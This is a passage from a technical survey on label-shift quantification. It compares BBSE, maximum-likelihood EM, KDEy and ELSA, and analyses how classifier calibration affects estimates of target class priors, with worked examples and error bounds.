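Maximum likelihood estimation with a recalibrated classifier usually beats BBSE, and Garg and colleagues conclude that this is because BBSE discards detail in the classifier's probabilities. Another possible reason was that maximum likelihood fits the weights better. To separate the two, they gave maximum likelihood only the coarse probabilities from the confusion matrix and tested it on the two normal distributions of the running example, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its error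 was about the same as that of BBSE for every sample size and size of shift. With detailed probabilities, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the shift.

The two methods agree so closely on coarse probabilities because they can differ only when inverting the matrix gives a negative weight. There are as many predicted labels as weights, so inversion reproduces the observed target shares exactly. If none of the resulting weights is negative, they are valid, and no others can make the observed labels more probable. Maximum likelihood must then return the same weights.

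In another test, Garg and colleagues averaged the true posterior for the two normal distributions within bins, and the error of maximum likelihood fell as they used more bins. In the running example, where the target prior is 0.80, using only the sign of $x$ loses a modest amount of precision. With 1,000 target inputs, the sign gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, even if we know the error rates exactly. No unbiased estimator could get below about 1.8 from the exact values of $x$, so using only the sign is equivalent to discarding about a quarter of the target sample.

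### Matching the whole distribution of scores

Distribution matching, which Forman introduced for two classes in 2005, uses the detail in the classifier's outputs without relying on them as probabilities. It measures how the outputs are distributed within each source class, then looks for the mixture of these distributions that best fits the outputs on the target. The proportions in the mixture are the estimated priors.

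A widely used version, HDy, represents each distribution as a histogram. With two bins split at one half, matching the histograms is the same as inverting the hard confusion matrix, except that matching allows only valid priors. More bins preserve more detail, but a full histogram becomes impractical with many classes. Moreo, González and del Coz (2024) calculate in *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* that 28 classes with eight bins each would need more than 23 million cells. Earlier methods therefore built a separate histogram for each class's probability, which loses the relationships between the probabilities.

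Moreo and colleagues instead place a small normal distribution around each labelled source prediction and add these up within each class, which gives a smooth density over full probability vectors. Their method, KDEy, chooses the priors for which the mixture of these densities best fits the target predictions. One variant chooses them by maximum likelihood, using the densities estimated from labelled data in place of the classifier's own probabilities. On 17 datasets with three or more classes, this variant had a significantly lower average error than the standard maximum likelihood method.

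Distribution matching requires label shift, classes with distinguishable score distributions, and enough held-out labelled predictions from every class to estimate those distributions. In principle it does not require calibration, because applying the same one-to-one function to every score changes the source and target distributions in the same way. In practice, such a change may still affect the estimate, because bins or smoothing that suit one set of scores may not suit another.

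*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) tested this by miscalibrating a two-class classifier. Adding a constant of up to 5 to the log-odds of every prediction pushed the probabilities towards the positive class but kept their order. KDEy and histogram methods with eight equal-width bins became less accurate as the constant grew. The paper's own histogram method was unaffected when its bins each held the same number of labelled examples, because such bins move with the scores.

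The hard confusion-matrix method also became much less precise under extreme miscalibration, although its 90% intervals still contained the true prior about as often as they should. It lost precision because it thresholds the classifier's output at one half. In the simulation, adding 5 to the log-odds of the true posterior would make the classifier label 99.5% of the negatives as positive, along with almost all the positives. The true and false positive rates would then differ by about half a percentage point, so the matrix would be nearly singular. Miscalibration therefore does not bias the hard version, but it can make it too noisy to use. The soft version, which has no threshold, maintained its performance.

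### Choosing a better function to match

The soft version matches the average probability of each class, but one could match other quantities. Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *ELSA*, start from a more general equation, which under label shift holds for any function $h$ of the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_s[w_y\,h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_t[h(x)].$$

Weighting the source examples by the true class weights makes the source average of $h$ equal to its target average. Setting $h$ to the classifier's probabilities gives the soft version of BBSE. ELSA uses a function designed to reduce the variance of the estimate, with one component for each class $j$ other than the last class, $k$:

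$$h_j(x) = \frac{f_j(x)-f_k(x)}{\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_y w_y^2 f_y(x) + \frac{1}{1-\rho}\sum_y w_y f_y(x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the source's share of all the examples. The denominator reduces the influence of inputs that probably belong to classes with large weights, because a few such source examples can dominate the average. Since $h$ itself depends on the weights, one way to solve the equations is to alternate between updating $h$ and updating the weights until they settle.

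Wrong probabilities change $h$, but the equation still holds at the true weights. ELSA therefore remains consistent as long as the solution is still unique, though it can become less precise. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 source and 4,000 target examples, recalibration cut the median squared error of maximum likelihood from 0.0020 to about 0.0007. ELSA without recalibration performed about as well as the best recalibrated version of maximum likelihood. In a larger test, ELSA took less than 2.5 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds for maximum likelihood with bias-corrected temperature scaling.

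### Recent comparisons

The broadest recent comparison is by Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*. It covers 42 text, image and tabular datasets with between 2 and 100 classes. They ranked six methods on each dataset by the average absolute error of the estimated priors, with 1 as the best rank:

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
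| KDEy with a new kernel | 1.9 |
| KDEy | 2.2 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.5 |
| BBSE | 4.1 |
| Counting predicted labels | 4.6 |
| Averaging probabilities | 5.7 |

The same paper proposes a new kernel designed for vectors that sum to one. KDEy with this kernel did significantly better than maximum likelihood, but not significantly better than the original KDEy. The comparison did not include ELSA.

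We can't tell from these ranks which method works best with a miscalibrated classifier, because the classifiers were either logistic regressions, which Moreo and colleagues regard as well calibrated, or neural networks that they had recalibrated. BBSE's main advantage, that it doesn't need a calibrated classifier, therefore mattered least in this comparison.

BBSE did better at estimating uncertainty. Moreo and colleagues also tested Bayesian versions of these methods, which return intervals designed to contain all the true priors 95% of the time. Before any tuning, the actual rate differed from 95% by an average of 13 percentage points for BBSE, 25 for maximum likelihood and 20 to 22 for the two versions of KDEy. The BBSE intervals were wider, as expected, because BBSE uses less of the information in each prediction.

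## What does maximum likelihood estimation need from the classifier?

Maximum likelihood estimation treats the classifier's probabilities as correct. It doesn't require measuring the classifier's error rates, but wrong probabilities can lead to wrong estimates of the priors, even with unlimited target data.

### The objective

The method chooses the class weights that make the observed target inputs most probable. Under label shift, the density of an input in a target with weights $w$ is $\sum_y p_s(x \mid y)\,p_s(y)\,w_y$. Nobody knows $p_s(x \mid y)$ for something like an image, but Bayes' rule turns the sum into $p_s(x)\sum_y p_s(y \mid x)\,w_y$. The factor $p_s(x)$ doesn't depend on the weights, so we can drop it. Replacing the unknown posterior with the classifier's output gives the objective

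$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\log \sum_y f_y(x)\,w_y\Big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\log f(x)^\top w\big],$$

which we maximise over non-negative weights with $\sum_y p_s(y)\,w_y = 1$. In practice, an average over the $n_t$ target inputs replaces the expectation.

The quantity $f(x)^\top w$ is the predicted ratio of target to source frequency for inputs like $x$. In the running example, the true weights are 1.6 and 0.4, so the predicted ratio for a positive sign is $1.6 \times 0.841 + 0.4 \times 0.159 = 1.41$. This matches the actual ratio, since positive signs make up 70.5% of the target and 50% of the source.

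### The EM algorithm

Saerens and colleagues maximise this objective with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for problems with missing data, which here are the target labels. If we knew the labels, the best estimate of each prior would be that class's share of them. EM instead fills in each label with probabilities, re-estimates the priors from those probabilities, and repeats.

Let $\hat\pi^{(m)}$ be the estimated priors after $m$ rounds, starting from the source priors. Each round has two steps:

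$$g^{(m)}_y(x) = \frac{\dfrac{\hat\pi^{(m)}_y}{p_s(y)}\,f_y(x)}{\sum_j \dfrac{\hat\pi^{(m)}_j}{p_s(j)}\,f_j(x)}, \qquad\qquad \hat\pi^{(m+1)}_y = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t} g^{(m)}_y(x_i).$$

The first step applies the Bayes update with the current estimate in place of the true priors. The second step averages the updated probabilities over the target data.

In the first round, the update leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged, so the first estimate is their average, 0.64 in the running example. The next four estimates are 0.71, 0.75, 0.77 and 0.78, and the sequence converges to 0.80. EM resolves the circularity from the first section by iterating toward priors that equal the average of the predictions updated with them.

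The second step follows from maximising the expected log-likelihood of the inputs and their missing labels together. The only part that depends on the new priors is

$$\sum_i \sum_y g^{(m)}_y(x_i)\,\log \pi_y,$$

and its maximum, for priors that sum to one, is the average in the second formula. By Jensen's inequality, this expected log-likelihood, plus a term that doesn't depend on $\pi$, never exceeds the true log-likelihood and equals it at the current estimate. Raising the lower bound therefore raises the likelihood too, or at worst leaves it unchanged.

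### Why there are no false peaks

An algorithm that only climbs could stop at a local maximum, and Saerens and colleagues warned that this might happen. Alexandari and colleagues later proved that it can't, because the objective is concave. For any two weight vectors $u$ and $v$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\log f(x)^\top\big(\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v\big) = \log\big(\lambda f(x)^\top u + (1-\lambda) f(x)^\top v\big) \ge \lambda \log f(x)^\top u + (1-\lambda)\log f(x)^\top v.$$

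The equality holds because $f(x)^\top w$ is linear in $w$, and the inequality holds because the logarithm is concave. Averaging over inputs preserves the inequality, and any mixture of two allowed weight vectors is also allowed, so every local maximum is a global maximum.

The objective is also bounded, since $f(x)^\top w$ can't exceed the largest weight, which is at most one divided by the smallest source prior. Alexandari and colleagues prove that EM converges to the maximum and note that standard convex optimisers would also work.

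This argument does not require calibration. EM converges just as reliably when the classifier's probabilities are wrong, so convergence is not evidence that the estimated priors are right. Concavity also does not guarantee a unique estimate, because the objective may be flat at its maximum.

### Why canonical calibration is enough

Saerens and colleagues assumed that the classifier's outputs are close to the true posterior. Garg and colleagues prove that a weaker pair of conditions is enough. If the classifier is canonically calibrated on the source and its soft confusion matrix is invertible, the true weights $w^*$ are the only maximiser of $L$. The proof uses the distribution of the classifier's outputs instead of that of its inputs.

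1. **Label shift carries over to the outputs.** Let $z = f(x)$ be the vector of probabilities. Its distribution within each class is the same in the source and the target, so its distribution over the whole target is $p_t(z) = \sum_y p_s(z, y)\,w^*_y$.

2. **Calibration makes the weights the only unknown.** Among source inputs with output $z$, class $y$ has frequency $z_y$, so $p_s(z,y) = p_s(z)\,z_y$. Hence $p_t(z) = p_s(z)\,z^\top w^*$.

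3. **Every candidate $w$ describes a possible target.** Define $p_w(z) = p_s(z)\,z^\top w$. This is a proper distribution, because its total is $\sum_y w_y\,\mathbb{E}_s[f_y(x)]$, which calibration makes equal to $\sum_y w_y\,p_s(y) = 1$.

4. **Maximising the objective matches the distributions.** The factor $p_s(z)$ cancels in the ratio of $p_t$ to $p_w$, so
$$L(w^*) - L(w) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\log\frac{z^\top w^*}{z^\top w}\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\log\frac{p_t(z)}{p_w(z)}\right].$$
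The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p_w$ to $p_t$. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So $w^*$ is a maximiser, and any other maximiser must produce the same distribution of outputs.

5. **Invertibility rules out other maximisers.** Suppose that $w$ also matches, and let $v = w - w^*$. Then $v^\top f(x) = 0$ for almost every source input, so $v^\top\,\mathbb{E}_s[f(x)f(x)^\top]\,v = 0$. Entry $(i,j)$ of the soft confusion matrix $M$ is the source average of $f_i$, counted only where the class is $j$. For a calibrated classifier this equals the average of $f_i f_j$, so $M = \mathbb{E}_s[f(x)f(x)^\top]$. If $M$ is invertible, $v$ must be zero.

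Garg and colleagues also prove that, under the same conditions, the estimate from a finite target sample converges to $w^*$ as the sample grows. Soft confusion-matrix estimation also requires the second condition, but only maximum likelihood requires calibration as well.

The sign classifier satisfies both conditions, although its outputs are often far from the true posterior. So does a calibrated version of the previous section's weak classifier, which was right only 52% of the time. The classifier therefore need not be accurate for the estimates to converge to the true priors, although *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* takes the original assumption of Saerens and colleagues to imply that it must be reasonably accurate.

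### Calibrated but uninformative

A classifier that always outputs the source priors is canonically calibrated, but it fails the second condition. Its value of $f(x)^\top w$ is $\sum_y p_s(y)\,w_y$, which is 1 for every allowed $w$. The objective is then zero everywhere, and every set of priors is a maximiser. With two equally common classes,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.25\end{pmatrix},$$

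which has no inverse. EM starts at the source priors and stays there, so it reports that nothing has shifted, whatever the target contains.

Maximum likelihood can also fail partially. Suppose a three-class classifier is calibrated but always gives classes 1 and 2 equal probabilities. The objective then depends only on $w_1 + w_2$ and $w_3$, so maximum likelihood may estimate the combined share of the first two classes correctly but can't determine how that share is split between them. EM keeps the split it started with, which is the one from the source.

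### What a wrong confidence does to the estimate

We can calculate the effect of miscalibration exactly in the running example. Suppose the sign classifier assigns class 0 a probability of $c > 1/2$ when the sign is positive and $1-c$ when it is negative. Let $p = 0.841$ be its true accuracy within each class, and let $a$ be the target prior of class 0. Garg and colleagues analyse the same example, but define $c$ one way in their statement and the opposite way in their proof. Here, $c$ is always the probability that the classifier assigns to the class it predicts.

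The share of positive signs in the target is

$$r = ap + (1-a)(1-p).$$

If the estimated prior is $\pi$, the weights are $2\pi$ and $2(1-\pi)$. According to the classifier's probabilities, the share of positive signs should then be $s = c\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$. The objective becomes

$$L = r\log(2s) + (1-r)\log\big(2(1-s)\big),$$

which is largest when $s = r$. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\hat\pi = \frac{r - (1-c)}{2c-1}.$$

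This is the confusion-matrix formula from the previous section with the stated confidence $c$ in place of the measured accuracy $p$. Substituting for $r$ and subtracting $a$ gives the error:

$$\hat\pi - a = \frac{(2a-1)(p-c)}{2c-1}.$$

With $a = 0.80$, the results are:

| Stated confidence | Estimated share of class 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 0.841 (calibrated) | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.73 |
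| 1.00 | 0.70 |

An overconfident classifier makes the estimated shift too small. High confidence implies few mistakes, so 29.5% negative signs implies that nearly 30% of the target belongs to class 1. At a confidence of 1, the estimate is the same as counting predicted labels. An underconfident classifier makes the estimated shift too large, because too many of the negative signs are treated as mistakes. Below a confidence of 0.705, the formula gives a value above 1, so the estimate is capped at 1.

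The error is proportional to $2a - 1$, so it is zero when the target is evenly split like the source. Testing the estimator on data without a shift would therefore not reveal this miscalibration. For any other target, the error is zero only if $c = p$, and Garg and colleagues conclude that calibration is necessary for this family of classifiers. They report an error four times as large because they add the errors in both weights, and each weight is twice the corresponding prior.

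The target data can't reveal the problem either. For every stated confidence above 0.705, some prior reproduces the observed share of positive signs exactly, so the maximum of the likelihood is the same for all of these confidences. Saerens and colleagues propose a likelihood ratio test for whether the priors have changed, which compares $2n_t L(\hat w)$ with a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is the number of classes. With 1,000 target inputs in these proportions, the statistic is about 173 for confidences of 0.75, 0.841 and 0.95 alike, far above the 1% threshold of 6.6. The test correctly detects a shift each time, but it can't identify which of the three estimates is right.

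### Sampling error and calibration error

Garg and colleagues extend this analysis to any number of classes. Up to constants, their bound on the error of the estimated weights is

$$\|\hat w - w^*\| \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{\text{constant}}{\sqrt{n_t}} + C\,\mathcal{E}(f)\right), \qquad \mathcal{E}(f)^2 = \mathbb{E}_s\big\|f(x) - P_s(y=\cdot \mid f(x))\big\|^2.$$

The first term is sampling error and the second is calibration error. $\mathcal{E}(f)$ is the typical distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual class frequencies among source inputs that receive the same prediction. The original bound divides the two terms by slightly different eigenvalues, but both eigenvalues are within constant factors of $\sigma$, the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}_t[f(x)f(x)^\top]$.

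We divide by the eigenvalue because it measures how sharply the objective curves in its flattest direction. Sampling noise and miscalibration both tilt the objective slightly, and the same tilt moves the peak further when the objective is flatter.

With a calibrated classifier and unlimited data, the slope of the log-likelihood at $w^*$ is zero. Sampling changes this slope by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n_t}$, because the slope is an average over $n_t$ inputs. Miscalibration changes it by an amount proportional to the average calibration error on the target. That error is at most the largest class weight times the average calibration error on the source, so a bigger shift can amplify the same source error.

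More target data reduces only the sampling error. In the running example, a stated confidence of 0.95 gives a calibration error of 7.2 percentage points, which exceeds the standard error once there are about 50 target inputs. Overconfidence also lowers the standard error, which with 1,000 inputs is 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 for the calibrated classifier. A 95% interval based on the smaller standard error would run from about 0.70 to 0.76 and miss the true value of 0.80.

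Reducing the calibration error requires labelled source data. Garg and colleagues show that after recalibration on $n_s$ held-out examples, $\mathcal{E}(f)$ is at most the smallest error that the chosen family of maps can achieve, plus a term of order $1/\sqrt{n_s}$.

### Why finer outputs help

The bound also explains why the coarse probabilities from a confusion matrix give less precise estimates. Suppose that we replace the outputs of a calibrated classifier with their averages $g(x)$ within cells. For any vector $v$,

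$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(v^\top f)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[(v^\top g)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_s\big[(v^\top (f-g))^2\big].$$

The last term can't be negative, so coarsening can't increase the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}_s[ff^\top]$. The same is true of the curvature of the objective at the true weights. In the running example, the smallest eigenvalue on the source is 0.275 for the true posterior and 0.233 for the sign classifier.

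In the binning experiment by Garg and colleagues, described in the previous section, the smallest eigenvalue of the curvature rose with the number of bins, as expected. It was 0.195 when the probabilities came from the confusion matrix, clearly lower than with four or more bins.

The experiment favoured fine bins because the true posterior was available, which made every bin average exact. In practice, the class frequencies in each bin are estimated from a limited source sample, and Garg and colleagues caution that more bins could then lead to overfitting and worse calibration. Finer outputs raise $\sigma$, but estimating them from too little data also raises $\mathcal{E}(f)$.

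### Guarantees for finite samples

Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves a bound that doesn't need one of the assumptions made by Garg and colleagues. If the classifier is canonically calibrated and its outputs distinguish the classes, then with probability at least $1 - e^{-\xi}$,

$$C\,\|\hat\pi - \pi\|_1^2 \le \frac{k\log(n_t/k) + \xi}{n_t}.$$

Here $\hat\pi$ and $\pi$ are the vectors of estimated and true target priors, and $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the class distributions and the classifier. The target inputs must be independent, and there must be at least $2.72k$ of them. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error shrinks at the same rate as before, $1/\sqrt{n_t}$.

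Lecestre removes the assumption that $f(x)^\top w$ stays above some positive number for every target input. That assumption can fail when a class disappears from the target. Suppose the target in the running example contains only class 0 and the classifier outputs the true posterior. The true weights are then 2 and 0, so $f(x)^\top w^*$ is twice the probability of class 0, which gets arbitrarily close to zero for very negative $x$. The earlier bound therefore doesn't apply, but Lecestre's does.

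The earlier bound is also uninformative for a perfect two-class classifier when class 1 is absent from the target. Every target output is then $(1, 0)$, so $\sigma$ is zero and the bound is infinite, although the estimate is exactly right. Lecestre's new bound covers this case because it requires only that the outputs distinguish the classes on the source.

The new bound is more useful for its rate than for its numerical value. The proof first bounds a squared distance between distributions, using a constant of 2.1 million. This squared distance can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until it drops below 1, which with two classes takes about 73 million target inputs. With the calibrated sign classifier, the estimated class prior already has a standard error of about 2 percentage points at 1,000 target inputs.

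For uncalibrated classifiers, the new bound is weaker than the bound by Garg and colleagues in two ways. First, it depends on the classifier's distance from the true posterior rather than on its calibration error. If the sign classifier states a confidence of 0.85 instead of 0.841, its estimate is off by less than one percentage point, but the new bound stays well above zero because the sign leaves out so much of the input. Second, the new bound limits the squared error by that distance, so a classifier four times closer to the posterior only halves the bound on the error itself. The bound by Garg and colleagues falls in proportion to the calibration error.

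### Contaminated target data

Lecestre also considers targets that contain inputs from none of the known classes, such as corrupted images or patients with an unfamiliar disease. Suppose that a share $\lambda_0$ of the target comes from some other distribution, which can be anything. For a classifier that outputs the true posterior, the bound on the priors among the remaining inputs becomes

$$C\,\|\hat\pi - \pi\|_1^2 \le \lambda_0 + \frac{k\log(n_t/k) + \xi}{n_t}.$$

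A similar bound holds for a fixed number of outliers, with their share of the sample in place of $\lambda_0$, even if each outlier comes from a different distribution.

The proof uses $\rho$-estimators, which are designed to withstand small departures from a model. They compare two candidate distributions through a bounded function of their likelihood ratio at each input, so no single input can dominate the comparison. Although maximum likelihood uses the logarithm, which is unbounded, Lecestre shows that the maximum likelihood estimate, when it exists, is also a $\rho$-estimator here because the candidate distributions form a convex set. It therefore has the same guarantees.

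The bound that assumes the true posterior also holds for a canonically calibrated classifier, with a constant that depends on how well the classifier's outputs distinguish the classes. This is because maximum likelihood uses only the outputs $f(x)$, so we can treat them as the inputs to the problem, and canonical calibration means that $f(x)$ is exactly the true posterior given $f(x)$.

In the running example, if 5% of the target is foreign, the estimate rises from 0.80 to 0.82 when the foreign inputs always produce a positive sign and falls to 0.75 when they always produce a negative one. The effect is limited because the classifier gives every input a probability between 0.159 and 0.841.

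More data doesn't remove this bias. With two classes and 1,000 target inputs, the sampling term in the bound (leaving out $\xi$) is about 0.012, so contamination well below 1% makes little difference. With 100,000 inputs, the sampling term is about 0.0002, and contamination of 1% would dominate.

### Comparing robustness with the confusion matrix

Lecestre sees these results as supporting an early finding by Saerens and colleagues that EM is more robust than the confusion-matrix method. They trained small neural networks on two equally common classes, each drawn from a normal distribution in 20 dimensions, and applied them to targets in which the first class made up 20%. To make the networks' probabilities worse, they reduced the amount of training data. With 1,000 target cases, the average results over ten runs were:

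| Training cases | Average distance from true posterior | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.107 | 22.0% | 24.7% |
| 500 | 0.139 | 22.1% | 25.3% |
| 200 | 0.183 | 24.1% | 27.5% |
| 100 | 0.202 | 24.9% | 28.5% |

EM's estimates were closer than the confusion matrix method's to the true prior of 20% in every row, and their error grew by only three percentage points as the average distance nearly doubled. EM also did better on two of three medical datasets. For diabetes, where the true prior was again 20%, EM estimated 24.8% and the confusion matrix method estimated 31.3%.

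But Saerens and colleagues measured the error rates on the data they had used to train the networks. This usually makes the measured rates too low, which leaves part of the counting bias uncorrected and would pull the estimates towards an even split, as in the table. The comparison may therefore reflect the reuse of training data more than the confusion-matrix method itself.

The new bounds also don't establish which method is more robust, since Lecestre proves no corresponding bound for the confusion matrix method. With the calibrated sign classifier, the two methods use the same formula, so contamination shifts their estimates by the same amount.

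## How weak can calibration be before maximum likelihood fails?

Canonical calibration is enough for maximum likelihood to find the true priors, provided the classifier's outputs also distinguish the classes. But canonical calibration is hard to verify. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) prove in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that distinguishing a canonically calibrated classifier from one that is far from calibrated takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of classes. A weaker condition would be more practical, and how weak it can be depends on the shift.

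### The exact requirement for one shift

We can derive the requirement from the slope of the objective, $L(w) = \mathbb{E}_t[\log f(x)^\top w]$. Garg and colleagues give its gradient, whose component for class $i$ is $\mathbb{E}_t[f_i(x)/f(x)^\top w]$. The weights must also satisfy $\sum_y p_s(y)\,w_y = 1$. At a maximum, moving weight from one class to another within this constraint can't raise the objective, so the slopes must be proportional to the source priors. If we multiply each slope by its weight and add them up, the total is exactly 1, so the constant of proportionality is also 1. Hence $w$ is a maximiser if and only if

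$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{f_i(x)}{f(x)^\top w}\right] = p_s(i) \quad \text{for every class with } w_i > 0,$$

and the left side is at most $p_s(i)$ for any class with weight zero. The condition is sufficient as well as necessary because the objective is concave.

Now let $w$ be the true weights, and write $\eta(x)$ for the true source posterior. Under label shift, inputs like $x$ are $\eta(x)^\top w$ times as common in the target as in the source. We can therefore turn the target average into a source average:

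$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[f_i(x)\,\frac{\eta(x)^\top w}{f(x)^\top w}\right] = p_s(i).$$

This is exactly what maximum likelihood requires of the classifier at a given shift. The fraction compares the true change in how common an input is with the change the classifier's probabilities imply. The two changes may differ for individual inputs, as long as the differences average out when weighted by $f_i(x)$. The rest of the formula depends only on the classifier's output, so we can replace $\eta(x)$ with the class frequencies among inputs that share that output.

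Multiplying both sides by $w_i$ gives a simpler reading. The left side becomes the target average of the Bayes-updated prediction for class $i$, and the right side becomes the target prior. So the true priors maximise the likelihood when the classifier, after an update with the true weights, is mean calibrated on the target. (A class that has vanished from the target must also satisfy the inequality above.)

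For one shift among $k$ classes, this gives only $k-1$ independent equations, and a badly calibrated classifier can satisfy them by chance. Suppose the sign classifier from the running example gives class 0 a probability of 0.90 for a positive sign and 0.136 for a negative one, where the true frequencies are 0.841 and 0.159. If class 0 makes up 80% of the target, the two errors cancel, and maximum likelihood returns 0.80. If class 0 makes up 50% of the target, maximum likelihood returns 0.53, so success at one shift is weak evidence of success at another.

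The requirement also fits the common form of calibration conditions, in which the residuals must average to zero after multiplication by certain test functions. Here the condition for class $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_y \big(\mathbf{1}[Y=y]-f_y(x)\big)\left(\frac{w_y\,f_i(x)}{f(x)^\top w} - \mathbf{1}[y=i]\right)\right] = 0.$$

Gopalan and colleagues study conditions of this form, called weighted calibration, and show that class-wise, confidence and top-label calibration are special cases. For two classes, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes the test functions as distinguishers, which test whether the true labels can be told apart from labels drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. For maximum likelihood, the classifier only has to pass the few tests that correspond to the actual shift.

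Those tests are easy to run. On labelled source data, the left side of the requirement is the average of $f_i(x)\,w_y/f(x)^\top w$, where $y$ is each example's true label. Anyone with candidate weights can estimate these $k$ averages directly, even when there are too many classes to check canonical calibration.

### No shift

If nothing has shifted, every weight is 1. The true and predicted probabilities both sum to one, so the fraction in the requirement is 1 for every input, and what remains is

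$$\mathbb{E}_s[f_i(x)] = p_s(i),$$

which is mean calibration. Top-label calibration doesn't guarantee it, so maximum likelihood can fail with a top-label calibrated classifier even when nothing has shifted. Consider three equally common types of input:

| Type | Predicted probabilities | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.4, 0.0) | (0.6, 0.0, 0.4) |
| B | (0.2, 0.8, 0.0) | (0.2, 0.8, 0.0) |
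| C | (0.0, 0.2, 0.8) | (0.0, 0.2, 0.8) |

The classifier is top-label calibrated because the highest probability in each row is correct. Its only error is in type A, where it gives class 2 the 40% that belongs to class 3, so the average prediction for class 2 is 0.467 when its true share is 0.333.

The error in the estimated priors is much larger than one would expect from this gap. The true source priors are 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40, but with unlimited data from the same population, maximum likelihood estimates them as 0, 0.95 and 0.05. The classifier predicts class 2 far more often than its source prior warrants, and maximum likelihood can fit those predictions only by raising the estimated prior for class 2.

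Confidence calibration can fail in the same way with just two classes. Suppose a classifier always reports a confidence of 0.7. It predicts class 1 for half of the inputs, and 90% of those predictions are right. It predicts class 2 for the other half, and 50% of those are right. Its overall accuracy is 70%, which matches its confidence, and 70% of the population belongs to class 1. Even without any shift, maximum likelihood estimates the share of class 1 as zero.

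One common adjustment would prevent both of these failures, but it repairs only the case without a shift. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* reports that Alexandari and colleagues get better results by replacing the source priors with the classifier's average predictions on the source data. When nothing has shifted, the target predictions have the same average, so the estimated weights are all 1.

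### Small shifts

For a small shift, write the weights as $w = 1 + \varepsilon v$, where $v$ is the direction of the shift and $\varepsilon$ its size. Expanding the requirement in powers of $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[f_i\,\frac{\eta^\top w}{f^\top w}\right] = \mathbb{E}_s[f_i] + \varepsilon\sum_j v_j\big(\mathbb{E}_s[f_i\eta_j] - \mathbb{E}_s[f_if_j]\big) + \text{terms in } \varepsilon^2 \text{ and higher}.$$

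The first term already equals the prior if the classifier is mean calibrated. For the second to vanish in every direction, we need

$$\mathbb{E}_s[f_i\,\eta_j] = \mathbb{E}_s[f_i\,f_j] \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

The left side is the soft confusion matrix, and the right side is the same matrix as implied by the classifier's own probabilities. Near zero shift, maximum likelihood solves the same linear equations as soft confusion-matrix estimation, but uses the implied matrix instead of the measured one.

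This explains why overconfidence made the estimated shift too small in the running example. When the sign classifier outputs a confidence of 0.95, it is still mean calibrated, so the estimate is correct when there is no shift. But the measured matrix entry for class 0 is 0.404, while the implied entry is 0.453. The classifier appears to separate the classes better than it does, so a smaller estimated shift accounts for the same change in predictions.

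Class-wise calibration guarantees only the diagonal of the matrix, where $i = j$. With two classes this fixes the other entries too, since the rows have known sums. With three classes, one number remains free, and it can do a lot of damage. The three-group example from the section on notions of calibration is class-wise calibrated:

| Group | Predicted probabilities | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|---|
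| A | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) |
| B | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.0, 0.4, 0.6) |
| C | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.0, 0.4) |

The classifier's probabilities imply that members of classes 2 and 3 should both receive an average probability of 0.28 for class 1, but the actual averages are 0.20 for members of class 2 and 0.36 for members of class 3.

Suppose again that class 3 disappears and classes 1 and 2 each make up half of the target. Groups A, B and C then make up 50%, 20% and 30% of the target. The predicted ratio of target to source frequency is $0.6 + 0.4w_2$ for group A, $0.6 + 0.4w_3$ for B and $0.6 + 0.4w_1$ for C. The actual ratios are 1.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so maximum likelihood can match them exactly with $w_1 = 0.75$, $w_2 = 2.25$ and $w_3 = 0$. It estimates the priors as 0.25, 0.75 and 0, but the true priors are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.

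The proportional error is the same for a smaller shift. If classes 1 and 2 each gain one percentage point at the expense of class 3, maximum likelihood estimates that class 1 has lost half a point and class 2 has gained two and a half. Confusion-matrix estimation with the same soft predictions estimates all of these shifts correctly because it measures the confusion matrix.

### Larger shifts

As the shift grows, the higher-order terms matter more. The $\varepsilon^2$ term involves averages of products of three probabilities, the next involves products of four, and so on.

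*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a series of increasingly strict conditions that fits this expansion. Degree-$d$ calibration requires that the residuals average to zero after multiplication by any polynomial of degree $d-1$ in the predicted probabilities. The paper applies this to many overlapping subpopulations as a standard of fairness, but here only the source population as a whole matters. Degree 1 is mean calibration, and degree 2 is the matrix condition for small shifts. A degree-$d$ calibrated classifier removes every error term of lower order than $\varepsilon^d$, so if its outputs distinguish the classes, the error in the estimated priors shrinks at least as fast as the $d$th power of the shift.

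*Low-Degree Multicalibration* bounds the number of training examples needed for low-degree calibration. For a fixed degree, this bound grows polynomially with the number of classes, while the corresponding bound for full calibration grows exponentially. Low-degree calibration is therefore realistic when there are many classes and the shift is moderate, although it leaves some error.

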